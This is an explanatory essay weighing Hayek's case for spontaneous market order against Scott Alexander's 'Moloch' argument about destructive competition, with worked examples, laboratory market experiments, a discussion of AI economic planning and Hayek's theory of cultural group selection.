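# Spontaneous order versus Moloch: whether to trust decentralized competition

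## Two judgements on competition that nobody directs

Spontaneous order is a pattern that arises from many people's actions under shared rules without anyone designing it. Languages, money and market prices are the usual examples. Liberal thinkers, above all the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), hold that competition under general rules produces such an order, and that no planner could design a better one. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, comes close to the opposite view. Moloch is Alexander's name for uncoordinated competition that destroys value even though no participant wants this. He expects such competition, if nothing stops it, to sacrifice whatever people care about to whatever helps competitors win. The argument is mainly about firms, but also about states, religions and species, and more recently the companies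 and governments building artificial intelligence.

Both sides can cite one of Alexander's examples, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to the United States. Growers who cut their costs can undercut the others, the others copy them or close, and Americans pay less for coffee. This fits the market order described in Hayek's *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), in which producers supply everything "at least as cheaply as anybody can still provide the last quantities" that buyers will pay for. Alexander looks at what the growers cut. If the coffee gets much worse, Americans will stop buying it, and if wages fall too far, Ethiopians will stop working there. But the land may be the habitat of a rare bird or another tribe's burial ground. Neither the buyers nor the workers penalize growers for destroying those, so Alexander expects growers to sacrifice them to stay competitive.

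Suppose a pound of coffee costs $2.00 to grow. One grower saves 20 cents a pound by pruning better. Another saves 20 cents a pound by dumping waste in a river, which costs the fishers downstream 50 cents for every pound of coffee. Both can now sell at $1.80, so they gain the same advantage over their rivals, and a buyer cannot tell from the price which one is dumping waste. But the better pruning makes the valley 20 cents a pound richer, while the dumping makes it 30 cents a pound poorer.

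The fishers' loss is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. A value, in this debate, is anything people care about, such as health, leisure, art or a clean river. Fitness is whatever makes a competitor, rule or value survive and spread, whether or not it is good; among coffee growers it mostly means a low price. Selection is the process by which fitter variants become more common, with or without anyone choosing them. Even if no grower changed her methods, plantations with low prices would expand and those with high prices would close. The debate is about how closely fitness follows value when nobody is in charge, and what it takes to keep them aligned.

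### Order that nobody designed

In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson attacked the habit of crediting every institution to a wise founder. He wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". His contemporary Adam Smith applied this idea to economics with the "invisible hand", by which people who pursue their own gain bring about a public benefit they did not intend. Hayek popularized Ferguson's phrase in the twentieth century, but he was concerned with a different problem. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* (Barry 1982) points out that Smith wanted to explain how self-interested people come to serve each other, while Hayek wanted to explain how ignorant people do. Even perfectly unselfish people would face Hayek's problem, because each would know only a small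 part of the relevant facts. Hayek's answer was that prices convey the knowledge that each person lacks.

Money shows how such an order can form. The Austrian economist Carl Menger worked out the steps in 1883, and Barry retells them. Under barter, a farmer with a goat who wants boots has to find a bootmaker who wants a goat. Some goods, such as salt or silver, are easier to trade than others. A few sharp traders notice this and begin to accept these goods even when they have no use for them, because they can trade them for what they do want. Others see the advantage and copy them. Each person who joins in makes the favoured good easier to trade, until nearly everyone takes it in payment. No trader set out to found a public institution, and nobody had to agree to one. Econlib calls such results "an unintended order of intentional action" and explains language in much the same way, with speakers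 trying to make themselves understood on particular occasions and some of their sounds catching on.

Hayek's favourite comparisons for social order came from physics. Nobody can build a crystal by placing the molecules one at a time, he observed, but a chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms. The chemist determines the general character of the result but not where a given molecule ends up. Hayek thought that general rules of law work on a society in the same way. He contrasted the order that grows under them with an organization, such as a firm or an army, in which somebody assigns the places. He called the market order a catallaxy. Unlike a firm or a household, it serves many people's separate aims and has no single ranking of ends.

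None of this shows that spontaneous order is good. Ferguson's own examples include the first man who followed a leader and did not foresee that he was setting a precedent for "permanent subordination", under which the rapacious would take his property. Menger held that a law should be judged by its usefulness, whatever its origin, and that the undesigned common law had often harmed the common good. Anyone who wants to trust competition therefore also has to argue that this particular undesigned order tends to serve people.

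### Alexander's question

Alexander's essay starts from the Moloch passage in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, a long curse on the god to whom parents once sacrificed their children. Alexander finds a question behind it: "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" Ginsberg's answer is Moloch. Alexander doesn't believe in the demon, but he finds the figure useful because imagining an agent behind the system shows how far the system is from being one.

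His purest example is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen, including the rulers, hates the arrangement, but each obeys because they expect the others to kill the first person who stops. They could all escape by stopping at the same moment, but no one inside the country can safely organize that.

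Alexander then goes through fourteen more realistic cases, among them arms races, fish farms that pollute the lake they share, cancer and the scramble for houses near good schools. He calls them multipolar traps. A multipolar trap is a situation in which each competitor gains by giving up a shared value, so that all give it up and all end worse off. "Multipolar" means that several parties hold comparable power and none can bind the others. (Four of the fourteen are milder: competition there doesn't grind anyone down to subsistence, but it does keep everyone stuck with a bad practice, as when scientific journals cannot afford to be the first to publish dull but reliable results.)

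He writes that "Any human with above room temperature IQ can design a utopia," which is compatible with Hayek's argument against planning, even though it seems to contradict it. His utopias are modest. In one, every country halves its army and spends the savings on infrastructure; in another, all hospitals use medical record systems that can exchange data. Rivals would have to act together to make these changes, but no planner would need to know what millions of people want or can make, which is the knowledge Hayek said no planner could have.

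For Alexander, rivals who want to act together basically need an agreement and some means of enforcing it, and governments are the clearest case of an institution that has both. With a central authority, he writes, someone who sees the whole can make all the parts fit together, "but then you risk Stalin". Without any, "you're stuck in every stupid multipolar trap Moloch can devise". He has some sympathy for the old argument for monarchy, that a king has already won every competition and so has no reason to sacrifice anything to the next one. This seems too generous to kings, who have to keep generals and courtiers loyal. Halfway through the essay he calls the trade-off between central authority and competition a really hard problem and leaves it unresolved, but by the end he wants a "Gardener" over the whole universe. Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose *Superintelligence* the essay draws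 on throughout, calls something of this kind a singleton, which is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to solve its coordination problems.

Alexander also replies to a writer who recommended submission to the forces that shape societies. He says that "there's no spontaneous order" and that any benefits from those forces are "an unlikely and contingent output of a blind idiot process".

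Almost ten years later the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *When "yang" goes wrong*, placed the essay within a wider attitude he calls deep atheism, "a fundamental mistrust towards Nature, and towards bare intelligence". (Yang is his shorthand for active control, and yin for letting things be.) His model of a deep atheist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. In Carlsmith's telling, fear of Moloch extends this mistrust to competition. Someone who no longer expects kindness from nature might still put some trust in evolution, in free markets, in "spontaneous order" or in the "techno-capital machine", and Alexander's message to that person is that "those gods just eat you too". The reason is that competition rewards power, which Carlsmith calls "orthogonal" to goodness, meaning that how powerful a thing is and how good it is can vary independently.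 On this view, trading some goodness for power therefore always improves the odds of winning.

That last step assumes that goodness is a competitive disadvantage, which does not follow from independence alone. A grower who loses no sales by being honest is under no pressure to stop. Carlsmith is reporting the argument more than endorsing it, and he treats how uncompetitive the different sorts of goodness are, even in the long run, as an open empirical question. He also leaves open how much coordination to expect from minds more intelligent than human ones, and where the actual economy would go if people simply let it run.

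### How far apart the two sides are

The two sides are closer on the coffee trade's pesticides and rivers than their slogans suggest. Hayek writes in the 1964 essay that the pursuit of income "does not by itself insure that this order will be of a beneficent character", and that people must also obey common rules of morals and law. They will follow some of these rules from habit, but the law has to enforce others, "since it would be in the interest of each individual to disregard them", although the order forms only if people generally obey. Hayek thus described the structure of a multipolar trap, with legal enforcement as the remedy, fifty years before Alexander's essay.

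Alexander worries that a plantation could raise its yield with a toxic pesticide that sickens unsuspecting customers before any government has caught up. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek had already described bans on "certain poisonous substances" and limits on working hours as fully compatible with competition. An article published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, quotes the passage and criticises him for it. According to Barry, Hayek also held that markets will not supply police or defence by themselves, and that pollution may call for collective action.

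Alexander concedes a good deal. He counts it "one of civilization's greatest advances" that firms now win partly by satisfying customers and politicians partly by satisfying voters, and he credits the success of capitalist democracies to this. He also lists what has held off the traps so far: spare resources, physical limits on how far anyone can push a worker or a body, the need to please customers and employees, and coordination through laws and customs. Some readers think he still concedes too little. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on an economics blog, argues that the gloom depends on assuming people are entirely selfish, and that assuming they are 95 per cent selfish would be enough for niceness to win.

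Hayek and Alexander therefore disagree about degree and conditions, and partly about the burden of proof. Hayek thought people had found good rules mostly through long experience, and he expected more improvement from "slow experimental piecemeal evolution" than from redesign. In his later work, this became a general preference for orders that grow over orders that people construct. One critic, writing in the debate journal Cato Unbound, thinks Hayek's own distinction between the two doesn't justify that preference. Alexander sees no reason to defer to what has evolved. Evolution also produced wasps whose young eat living caterpillars from the inside, and he doesn't expect social evolution to produce kinder results unless kindness happens to help a society win. An enforcer isn't an easy answer for either of them, because Hayek's general rules require a government, which is an organization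 with its own purposes, and governments can fall into several of Alexander's fourteen traps.

They also differ over how long the favourable conditions will last. Hayek's case assumes that producers need one another's work and custom. Alexander agrees that this need protects people, but thinks technology will remove it. The Ethiopian plantation treats its pickers tolerably because they could leave. Once a machine picks coffee better and more cheaply than the pickers do, the owner loses nothing if they leave.

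## How prices and rivalry use knowledge that no planner holds

Alexander's fear about the coffee-picking machine concerns bargaining power, while Hayek's main argument for the market concerns knowledge. Hayek made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), during a long dispute over whether a socialist state could run an economy rationally. Ludwig von Mises, an older Austrian economist, had claimed twenty-five years earlier that a society without market prices could not maintain an extensive division of labour. Opponents jeered at first, but by 1945 the socialist economist Oskar Lange had promised Mises a statue in the halls of the future Central Planning Board.

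Hayek argues that nobody has all the information needed to calculate the best use of an economy's resources. Each person has a few pieces of it, often incomplete and sometimes at odds with other people's. He grants that if one mind knew every resource, every technique and everybody's preferences, finding the best use would be a mathematical problem, and that economists had already worked out what a solution must look like. But he thinks this is the wrong problem, because no one has that knowledge. Everyone in an economy makes plans, so he sees the choice as between planning by one authority and planning by many separate people, and he considers the better system to be the one that makes fuller use of what people know.

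Hayek grants that a committee of experts may be able to collect the best scientific knowledge, but he is concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, someone might know that a machine is idle, or that a warehouse holds a surplus that could cover a late delivery. Shippers make a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. Such facts can be worth a lot for a short time, and people mostly learn them on the job.

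If nothing ever changed, a planner could draw up one plan and keep to it. Hayek thinks economists underrate change because they look at national totals, which are fairly steady. But the totals are steady only because people adjust every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver.

A planner who collects reports from a whole country works from statistics, which count unlike things as one resource. A figure for tin in stock leaves out which port the tin is in and how pure it is, and those details may decide whether a particular factory can use it. Hayek concludes that the person on the spot must make the decision. That person knows her own warehouse but little about the rest of the world. She needs to know how much harder each thing she uses has become to get, compared with the others, but not why. She can judge this roughly from changes in price.

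### The tin example

Hayek asks readers to imagine that a source of tin has closed somewhere in the world, or that someone has found a new use for tin. The price goes up and users all economize on tin, though most of them never find out which of the two happened.

Suppose the mines produce 100 tonnes of tin a month and three users buy all of it. Then one mine closes and output falls to 80 tonnes. The table compares a price rise with a rule that cuts every user's supply by 20 per cent. "Loss" is the value to each user of the tin they no longer get.

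| User | Tonnes before | Worth per tonne | Loss after a price rise | Loss after an equal 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | 40 | $30 | $0 | $240 |
| Cannery | 40 | $20 | $0 | $160 |
| Toymaker | 20 | $12 | $240 | $48 |
| Total | 100 | | $240 | $448 |

At any price between $12 and $20, the toymaker stops buying and the other two keep buying, so the 20 missing tonnes come out of the least valuable use. The equal cut costs the users nearly twice as much because it also takes tin from the solder maker. The higher price also moves money from the users to the owners of the remaining mines, which changes who gains but not the total. The toymaker would have dropped out in the same way if the mine had stayed open and a new customer had bid $25 a tonne for 20 tonnes.

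A planner who knew the figures in the third column could do equally well. But the planner would have to ask users for them, and users who expect a ration based on their answers have a reason to exaggerate. In a market, a toymaker who pretends that tin is worth more to her than it is pays $15 for tin that is worth $12 to her.

The planner could also make the equal cut and then let the users resell. The toymaker would sell her remaining 16 tonnes to the other two, and the total loss would fall to $240 again. She would be better off than after a simple price rise because she would have the money from the sale. A government can therefore influence who starts with what and still leave the final allocation to trade.

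"Worth" in this example means willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need. Suppose the third user makes cheap medicine tins for poor villages instead of toys, and can pay no more than $12 a tonne because her customers have little money. She still drops out first, and the measured loss is still $240. If her customers' incomes doubled and she could pay $24, the cannery would give up the 20 tonnes instead, even though the villagers' need for medicine had not changed. So the price system saves tin with the least loss only if a dollar counts the same whoever spends it, and few people believe that of a dollar spent on medicine and a dollar spent on toys.

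### The first welfare theorem

Economists also often argue for competitive markets using the first welfare theorem. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each proved a general version of it in 1951. According to the theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. This holds if everything people care about has a market and a price, buyers and sellers know what they are trading, each of them is too small to influence prices, and everyone would always like a little more of something.

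The proof is short when people only exchange goods that already exist. Let person *i* start with the goods *eᵢ* and end up with *xᵢ* at the equilibrium prices *p*. Suppose someone preferred another allocation *x′* and no one preferred *x*. Anyone who prefers *x′* could not have afforded *x′ᵢ*, or they would have bought it, so *p·x′ᵢ > p·eᵢ*. For everyone else *p·x′ᵢ ≥ p·eᵢ*, since otherwise they could have afforded something slightly better than *x′ᵢ*. Summed over everyone, the goods in *x′* cost more than all the goods that exist. But an allocation can only include goods that exist, so there is no such *x′*.

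Pareto efficiency is a low standard. If one person owns everything and the rest starve, the allocation may well be efficient, because feeding the others would leave the owner with less. The fishers' river also fails to meet the requirement that everything has a price.

Hayek made a different complaint before Arrow and Debreu published. His 1946 lecture *The Meaning of Competition* (republished by FEE in 2016) goes through the textbook conditions for "perfect competition": a uniform product with many small buyers and sellers, free entry to the market, and complete knowledge of the relevant facts. The third condition requires producers to know what customers want and the lowest cost at which anyone can make the product. In Hayek's view, competition has to uncover these facts. In a perfectly competitive market, nobody could advertise, undercut a rival or improve a product, so nobody would be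 competing.

Hayek gives the example of a producer who alone knows how to halve the cost of an article but lowers its price by only a quarter. Suppose everyone else makes a pan for $10, while she makes it for $5 and sells it for $7.50. By the standard of perfect competition, her price is 50% too high. Yet on each pan her customers save $2.50 and society saves $5 worth of labour and metal. Hayek would compare her market with one in which competition was prevented, for example by allowing only firms with a government licence to make pans.

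This is a fair answer to someone who wants to license pan makers, but it's too easy a test for Alexander's cases, where the alternative is usually competition with one more rule. The coffee market might do far better than a licensing board and still do worse than it would with a ban on dumping waste.

### Competition as discovery

Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture published in English in 2002, extends the argument from using knowledge to finding it. He points out that holding a race or an examination would be absurd if everyone knew the result beforehand. Market competition, likewise, is useful only insofar as nobody can predict its results. If somebody already knew the best way to make everything, competition would be a very wasteful way of putting it into practice.

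Competition has to disappoint people. Suppose three firms each build enough pumps to supply 100 farms, but there are only 180 farms. At least one firm has made a mistake, and none of them could have found out which without trying to sell the pumps. The firm that loses customers cuts back or makes something else, and after enough of these corrections people's plans fit together fairly well. Hayek compares this to negative feedback, as in a thermostat.

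The corrections have little to do with merit because they come from changes nobody foresaw. A careful pump maker can lose her income because someone a thousand miles away found a cheaper metal. Hayek accepts this, and calls the market a game of both skill and luck whose rules increase the total winnings but leave each person's share partly to chance.

Hayek also says that people whose income depends on the market have to copy their rivals' improvements, and he calls competition "a kind of impersonal coercion", a phrase that would fit Alexander's argument too. Hayek thinks the coercion is useful, especially in poor countries, because a few people who try something new can make everyone else change their habits. But the same pressure leads growers to copy both a better way of pruning and a neighbour's dumping.

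The lecture also argues that if the market order is a catallaxy, with no single ranking of ends, it can use what all its members know and serve conflicting aims, but it can't guarantee that more important needs are met before less important ones. Hayek thinks this is one of the main reasons people rebel against it. Without a single ranking, nobody can add up the results into one score either. He claims only that a catallaxy improves the chances of any person picked at random, compared with the methods actually available. This is in tension with the tin example, where the price rise looks better than the equal cut because dollars are added up.

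Hayek conceded that, in the cases that matter, nobody can verify that competition works well. To measure how much it discovered, an observer would have to know everything there was to discover, and anyone who knew that would not need competition. Economists could test it in artificial situations where they already knew the answer, but he thought this would hardly be worth the effort. He allowed one empirical check, comparing societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and he thought history had shown that the former did better.

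The comparison of societies is weaker evidence than he suggests. Societies that rely on competition have usually also differed from others in their courts, wars and politics, and a good overall record for competition doesn't show how well it works in a particular trade. But he was too pessimistic about artificial tests. People hide a parcel themselves to test whether a search dog can find it, and so learn whether to rely on the dog when nobody knows where to look. An economist had already tested markets in this way by 1968.

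### Markets in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith reported ten experiments he ran over six years, mostly with undergraduates. He divided a class into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer got a card with the highest price she was allowed to pay, each seller got one with the lowest price he could accept, and nobody saw anyone else's card. They called out bids and offers for five to ten minutes, and anyone could accept. Each pair that made a deal dropped out until the next round, when everybody started again with the same cards.

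In the first experiment there were eleven cards on each side, running from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply and demand cross at six trades and a price of $2.00, but the rules don't force this result. If each buyer had traded with the seller whose card showed the same number, all eleven pairs could have traded and nobody would have gained anything. When the six best buyers trade with the six cheapest sellers, they gain $7.50 in total. A market's allocative efficiency is the share of the maximum possible gain that its traders achieve.

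The average price rose from $1.80 in the first round to $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03 in the next four. In the fourth round there were seven trades, because one buyer and one seller who should have stayed out got in, and efficiency was at most 93 per cent. In the fifth round exactly the right six buyers and six sellers traded, so efficiency was 100 per cent. Nobody in the room knew the supply or the demand, and there were only 22 traders, far fewer than perfect competition requires.

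Prices moved strongly towards the predicted level in eight of the ten experiments. In one of the two exceptions, every seller had the same minimum of $3.10, and the price stuck about 20 cents above it, apparently because no seller wanted to trade without a profit. When Smith repeated the design with real money, including a few cents for each completed trade, every deal in the third round was at $3.10. The other exception shows that a small change in the rules can spoil the result. Smith let only the sellers call out prices, and the average began at $2.50, above the predicted $2.25, then fell to about $2.12 as buyers who had overpaid in the first round refused high offers. When he allowed buyers to make bids again, prices moved back towards $2.25.

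Hayek's problem is how to adapt to change, but Smith kept supply and demand constant within most of his experiments. In one experiment, Smith raised demand partway through, which moved the predicted price from about $3.13 to $3.45. Prices had been almost perfectly stable, but they then overshot to an average of $3.68, and two sellers whose costs were above the predicted price made sales. In the next round the average was $3.52, and no one who should have stayed out made a trade.

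Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with computer programs that made random bids and offers. The programs learned nothing and had no strategy. When Gode and Sunder barred them from buying for more than the good was worth to them or selling for less than it cost them, efficiency rose close to 100 per cent. They concluded that the result came mostly from the structure of the auction, and hardly at all from the traders' intelligence or motives. This would strongly support Hayek's view that people needn't understand the market for it to work.

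Gode and Sunder's experiment with random traders proves less than it seems to. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on losing trades isn't a market rule. An auctioneer can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but she can't stop them from overpaying, because she doesn't know what the good is worth to each of them. A program that never makes a losing trade is already somewhat rational, and it uses the private knowledge that Hayek said only the person on the spot has. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* drops Gode and Sunder's rule of cancelling all outstanding bids and offers after every trade, which gave the random traders many fresh chances. Without this rule, refusing losing trades was no longer enough for efficiency, and traders who could learn did much better.

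Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices among the random traders never settle. The median standard deviation of prices within a round was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders. Hayek's tin user judges how scarce tin is by its price, and a price that jumps about at random would mislead her. The random traders still captured nearly all the gains from trade, so it seems that an auction can easily match buyers with sellers, but that informative prices require traders who pay attention.

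These markets all leave out the things that worry Alexander. The cards contain everything anyone cares about, so trades can't harm outsiders such as fishers downstream, and nobody can invent a new product or a new way to cheat. No general proof fills this gap. Smith wrote in 2015 that mathematical economists had looked for a theorem about decentralized processes as fundamental as the welfare theorem and had failed to find one.

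### Whether AI could plan an economy

Hayek conceded in the 1968 lecture that the market produces less than people could if all the knowledge anyone "possessed or could acquire" were gathered at one central point and entered into a computer. He thought this was an unfair standard for judging the market, because nobody knew how to meet it. Some people now hope that AI will. The economist Daron Acemoglu discusses this hope as "AI socialism" in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate.

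AI weakens one part of Hayek's 1945 argument. His planner had to lump unlike things together because no office could handle the details. A modern database can record the port, purity and owner of every crate of tin, and a model can use all of it. If lumping were the planner's only problem, better computers would gradually solve it.

Acemoglu replies that Hayek was mainly concerned with how people adapt to change, which involves creating information as well as processing it. Before the price of tin rose, the toymaker had never asked how little tin she could manage with. When it reaches $15, she experiments with thinner plating and finds that half as much will do. No database could have contained that fact, because nobody knew it until the higher price gave her a reason to experiment. Hayek argued in 1968 that much of people's useful knowledge is an ability to notice opportunities, which they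 couldn't list for a government agency and can use only once prices show what others want.

An AI planner might run such experiments itself, by announcing trial prices and watching what people do. Lange proposed something similar for a human planning board in the 1930s, and an AI could adjust the prices much faster. This would probably work for tin but less well for new products, because the planner would run only the experiments it thought worth running. In a market, the woman with the cheap pan doesn't have to persuade anyone beforehand except perhaps a lender, and if one lender turns her down she can try another.

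AI also makes the economy harder to plan. Firms and households with the same tools as the planner can redesign products, switch suppliers and change prices more often. They can also use AI to guess what the planner will do and act on the guess. The planner could forbid private use of AI, but would then lose whatever people would have discovered with it. It's hard to know whether planning ability or the economy's complexity would grow faster. I expect the answer to differ between, say, an electricity grid and the fashion trade.

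Acemoglu's other reply is that even a planner who can compute everything could still pursue bad ends. Stalin, he argues, had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and he used it to take as much grain as possible, in a famine that killed five million people.

Acemoglu doubts that markets will keep information decentralized when a few companies own the models most people get their answers from. In 2023 he had Alphabet and Microsoft in mind, but the worry applies to any companies in that position. He concludes that decentralization is still desirable and that governments may have to regulate to preserve it. Hayek's argument, though often used against regulation, can therefore also support some regulation.

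### Harmful discoveries

Hayek mostly takes it for granted that what competition discovers is worth having. Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, points out that Hayek considers only the discovery of which plans will work at current prices, which Witt calls situational knowledge. Markets also lead firms to develop new materials, machines and products, which Witt calls technological knowledge. Hayek expressly sets this second kind aside in his 1968 lecture, although it may be the more important achievement of markets in the long run.

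New technology upsets people's plans instead of fitting them together. When rivals have competed away the profits on an old product, a firm can earn more by inventing a new one, which others then copy. For a time, each success encourages the next. Workers and owners in the old trade lose income, and they can't insure against inventions nobody has thought of yet, so Witt suggests that voters who support welfare payments may be seeking that insurance from the state. Hayek had treated most such demands as attempts by particular groups to protect their position.

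Witt's main example is chlorofluorocarbons, gases that manufacturers sold as a cheap refrigerant and a propellant for hair spray. The gases had been in wide use for years before scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. The price worked just as Hayek described. It reflected how cheap the gases were to make, and buyers switched to them. It could not reflect the damage to the ozone layer because nobody knew about it, including the manufacturers. Witt writes that "what cannot be predicted cannot be taxed, traded, or prohibited". The coffee grower who dumps waste in the river is an easier problem, since a government that knows about the dumping can tax or forbid it.

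He thinks this leaves liberals with a dilemma. They believe that an inventor should be free to sell her invention, and also that other people have a right not to be harmed by it. When nobody knows what the harm will be, these principles don't settle where to draw the line, and in practice voters decide by how much risk they are willing to take. This is no argument for central planning, since a planner wouldn't know the harm either. But a planner could introduce a new gas in one region and wait to see whether it is safe. Under competition, a refrigerator maker who waits ten years to find out may lose her customers to competitors who don't wait.

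## How competing groups select rules and open societies correct errors

The refrigerator maker's competitors could sell untested gases because no rule stopped them. Whether competition does good or harm depends partly on rules about who owns what, which promises are binding and which harms people may do to each other. Hayek argued in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), his last book, that good rules themselves come from competition between groups of people. In his account, groups adopted rules without understanding their benefits, and groups with more useful rules grew in numbers and wealth and displaced the others.

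The rules Hayek has in mind are mostly those of commerce, such as private property, honesty, contract and saving. Humans evolved in small bands, and he thinks their instincts still favour sharing with companions and distrusting strangers. Long-distance trade requires people to keep promises to strangers, and sometimes to fill an order from abroad while a neighbour goes without. People resented these rules and couldn't explain them. Hayek denies that anyone chose them and writes that "these constraints selected us".

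Suppose a village leaves each field unplanted every third year because the priest says the spirits of the soil need rest. The next village has no such belief, plants every field every year and eats better for a few years, until the soil wears out. The first village ends up with more people. Families from the second may move there or copy the custom, or the first village may take their land. The custom spreads in each case, and the villagers go on crediting the spirits. Hayek, who was not a believer, thought that religion had often worked like this. A useful custom may need generations to show its benefits, and fear of the spirits keeps people following it until then.

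In Hayek's theory, new rules start when someone breaks an old one. *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, 2000) quotes a 1979 passage in which Hayek describes the first people to barter with outsiders, or to lend money at interest, as lawbreakers. They acted for their own advantage, and their groups happened to prosper. On this theory, nobody could have known in advance which lawbreakers would prove useful.

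(Hayek fell ill before he finished *The Fatal Conceit*, and the philosopher W. W. Bartley prepared it for publication. Caldwell doubts that anyone will ever know how much of it Bartley wrote. But the theory of group selection is Hayek's own, since it already appears in his work of 1979.)

### Survival and goodness

Some critics took Hayek to be saying that whatever survives is good. One of them, quoted in Whitman's *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, concluded that Hayek must find even Nazism acceptable. Whitman agrees with the critics that evolved systems can be inefficient or undesirable, but he denies that Hayek ever said otherwise.

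The book supports Whitman. Hayek does not claim that the traditions that win are "necessarily 'good'", just as he does not claim that cockroaches have moral value because they have lasted a long time. "Evolution cannot be just," he says, because it rewards luck and discoveries that nobody foresaw. He sees no reason to think selection had much to do with happiness. He even allows that some practices that helped groups grow may have involved killing infants and abandoning the old and sick. Alexander could have cited these passages alongside his example of the wasps.

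Hayek claims that an understanding of cultural evolution should "place the burden of proof on those wishing to reform" established rules. He doesn't assume that every surviving rule helps its group, partly because rulers have so often interfered, and he wants economists to show how a given rule helps. A young farmer in the first village may think the idle fields are a waste. She may be right, but on Hayek's view she should suspect that the custom has a benefit she can't see, and plant one idle field before asking the village to give up the custom.

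How much benefit of the doubt a rule deserves should depend on how it spread. If families moved to the village freely, they preferred life there, though the custom may not have been the reason. Hayek uses this kind of evidence when he points to the poor who left the countryside for the shanty towns around Cairo and São Paulo, and concludes that people "will usually choose civilisation if they have the choice". If the village took its neighbours' land by force, the custom's spread shows at most that it fed enough soldiers. Hayek treats these routes much alike because they all end with more people living under the winning rules, but they differ greatly as evidence that a rule is worth keeping.

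In *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* (2013), the political scientist Larry Arnhart discusses an apparent contradiction in Hayek's thought. Hayek recommends a liberal market order as desirable, yet he says that evolution depends little on what anyone desires. Arnhart accepts the economist Viktor Vanberg's solution, which distinguishes between kinds of desire. The market frustrates people's wish for the closeness of a small band, but it attracted them because it satisfies other wishes better. This solution works for rules that spread by migration or imitation, but it can't justify a rule that spread by conquest.

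### Which groups win, and how

Zywicki (2000), in *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?*, notes that Hayek never made clear what was competing, or whether better rules spread by voluntary adoption or by conquest. Caldwell finds a partial answer in a 1967 essay, where Hayek says that individuals pass rules on to one another, while selection acts on the order those rules produce in the group as a whole.

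Vanberg objects that a rule can be good for a group and bad for the members who obey it. Imagine two villages of 100 traders each. In the first, 80 traders keep their promises and 20 cheat; in the second, the numbers are reversed. Honest dealing makes a whole village richer, so honest traders raise 1.8 children each in the first village and 1.2 in the second. (For simplicity, each child has one parent and behaves as that parent did.) Cheats share in their village's wealth and also keep what they steal, so in each village they raise 0.1 more children than honest traders do.

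| | Honest, before | Cheats, before | Honest, after | Cheats, after | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest village | 80 | 20 | 144 | 38 | 80% → 79% |
| Mostly cheating village | 20 | 80 | 24 | 104 | 20% → 19% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 168 | 142 | 50% → 54% |

Honest traders' share of the population falls in each village but rises overall, because the village with more of them grows faster. Hayek's argument depends on something like this happening. But if the villages stay separate, the cheats' share keeps rising in both until hardly any honest traders are left. The more honest village can prevent this by fining its cheats. If the fines leave each cheat with 0.2 fewer children, the honest traders' share rises inside that village too.

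Fining a cheat takes time and makes an enemy, so each villager would rather leave it to someone else. Zywicki replies, following the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, that punishment can be a small burden for those who impose it, and that a group can hand the job to a church or a court. This makes group selection possible, but punishment can hold almost any rule in place. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson say so in the title of a paper Zywicki cites, "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". Alexander's country of electric shocks would be an example of "anything else". Competition between groups could eliminate such a country only if it had neighbours with better rules.

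Zywicki's best evidence that selection among groups can work comes from breeding hens. Farmers used to breed from the hens that laid the most eggs, but some of those hens laid more because they bullied the others. When W. M. Muir and his colleagues bred from the most productive cages instead, annual egg production rose by 160 per cent in six generations, and far fewer hens died. However, the breeders chose to select for eggs, whereas nobody chooses what human groups are selected for. A group may spread because it has many children, sends out missionaries or fights well.

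War is the hardest of these cases for Hayek's theory. Arnhart complains that Hayek mentions it only briefly, although battles decided many of the turning points in the history of civilization. Hayek supposed that commercial peoples would usually be stronger in war, but he also describes how Rome subdued Corinth and Carthage, the leading commercial centres of their region, after they had neglected their armies for trade. Direct evidence of one group's rules displacing another's is also scarce. Zywicki says that Sober and Wilson examine only one example in depth, the struggle between the Nuer and Dinka peoples.

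### Whether market morality still wins

Even if commercial rules won in the past, they may not be winning now. In *More Fatal Conceits*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that Hayek saw governments repeatedly restrict markets in the later periods of civilizations. If cultural evolution is now leading people away from capitalism, Hanson asks, why not conclude that less capitalism is better adapted? He thinks Hayek's answer comes from economic theory and the wealth of capitalist countries, and hardly at all from evolution.

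The burden of proof can also fall on those who want a smaller state. Sweden has had public pensions for more than a century, so a Swede who wants to abolish them is now the reformer. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson argued that selection also works on types of economic system, and that this points to a mixed economy. Zywicki answers that a welfare state supports free riders and would probably lose to its rivals. Yet nearly all of the world's richest countries have combined markets with large public spending for generations, so if free riding does defeat welfare states, it does so slowly.

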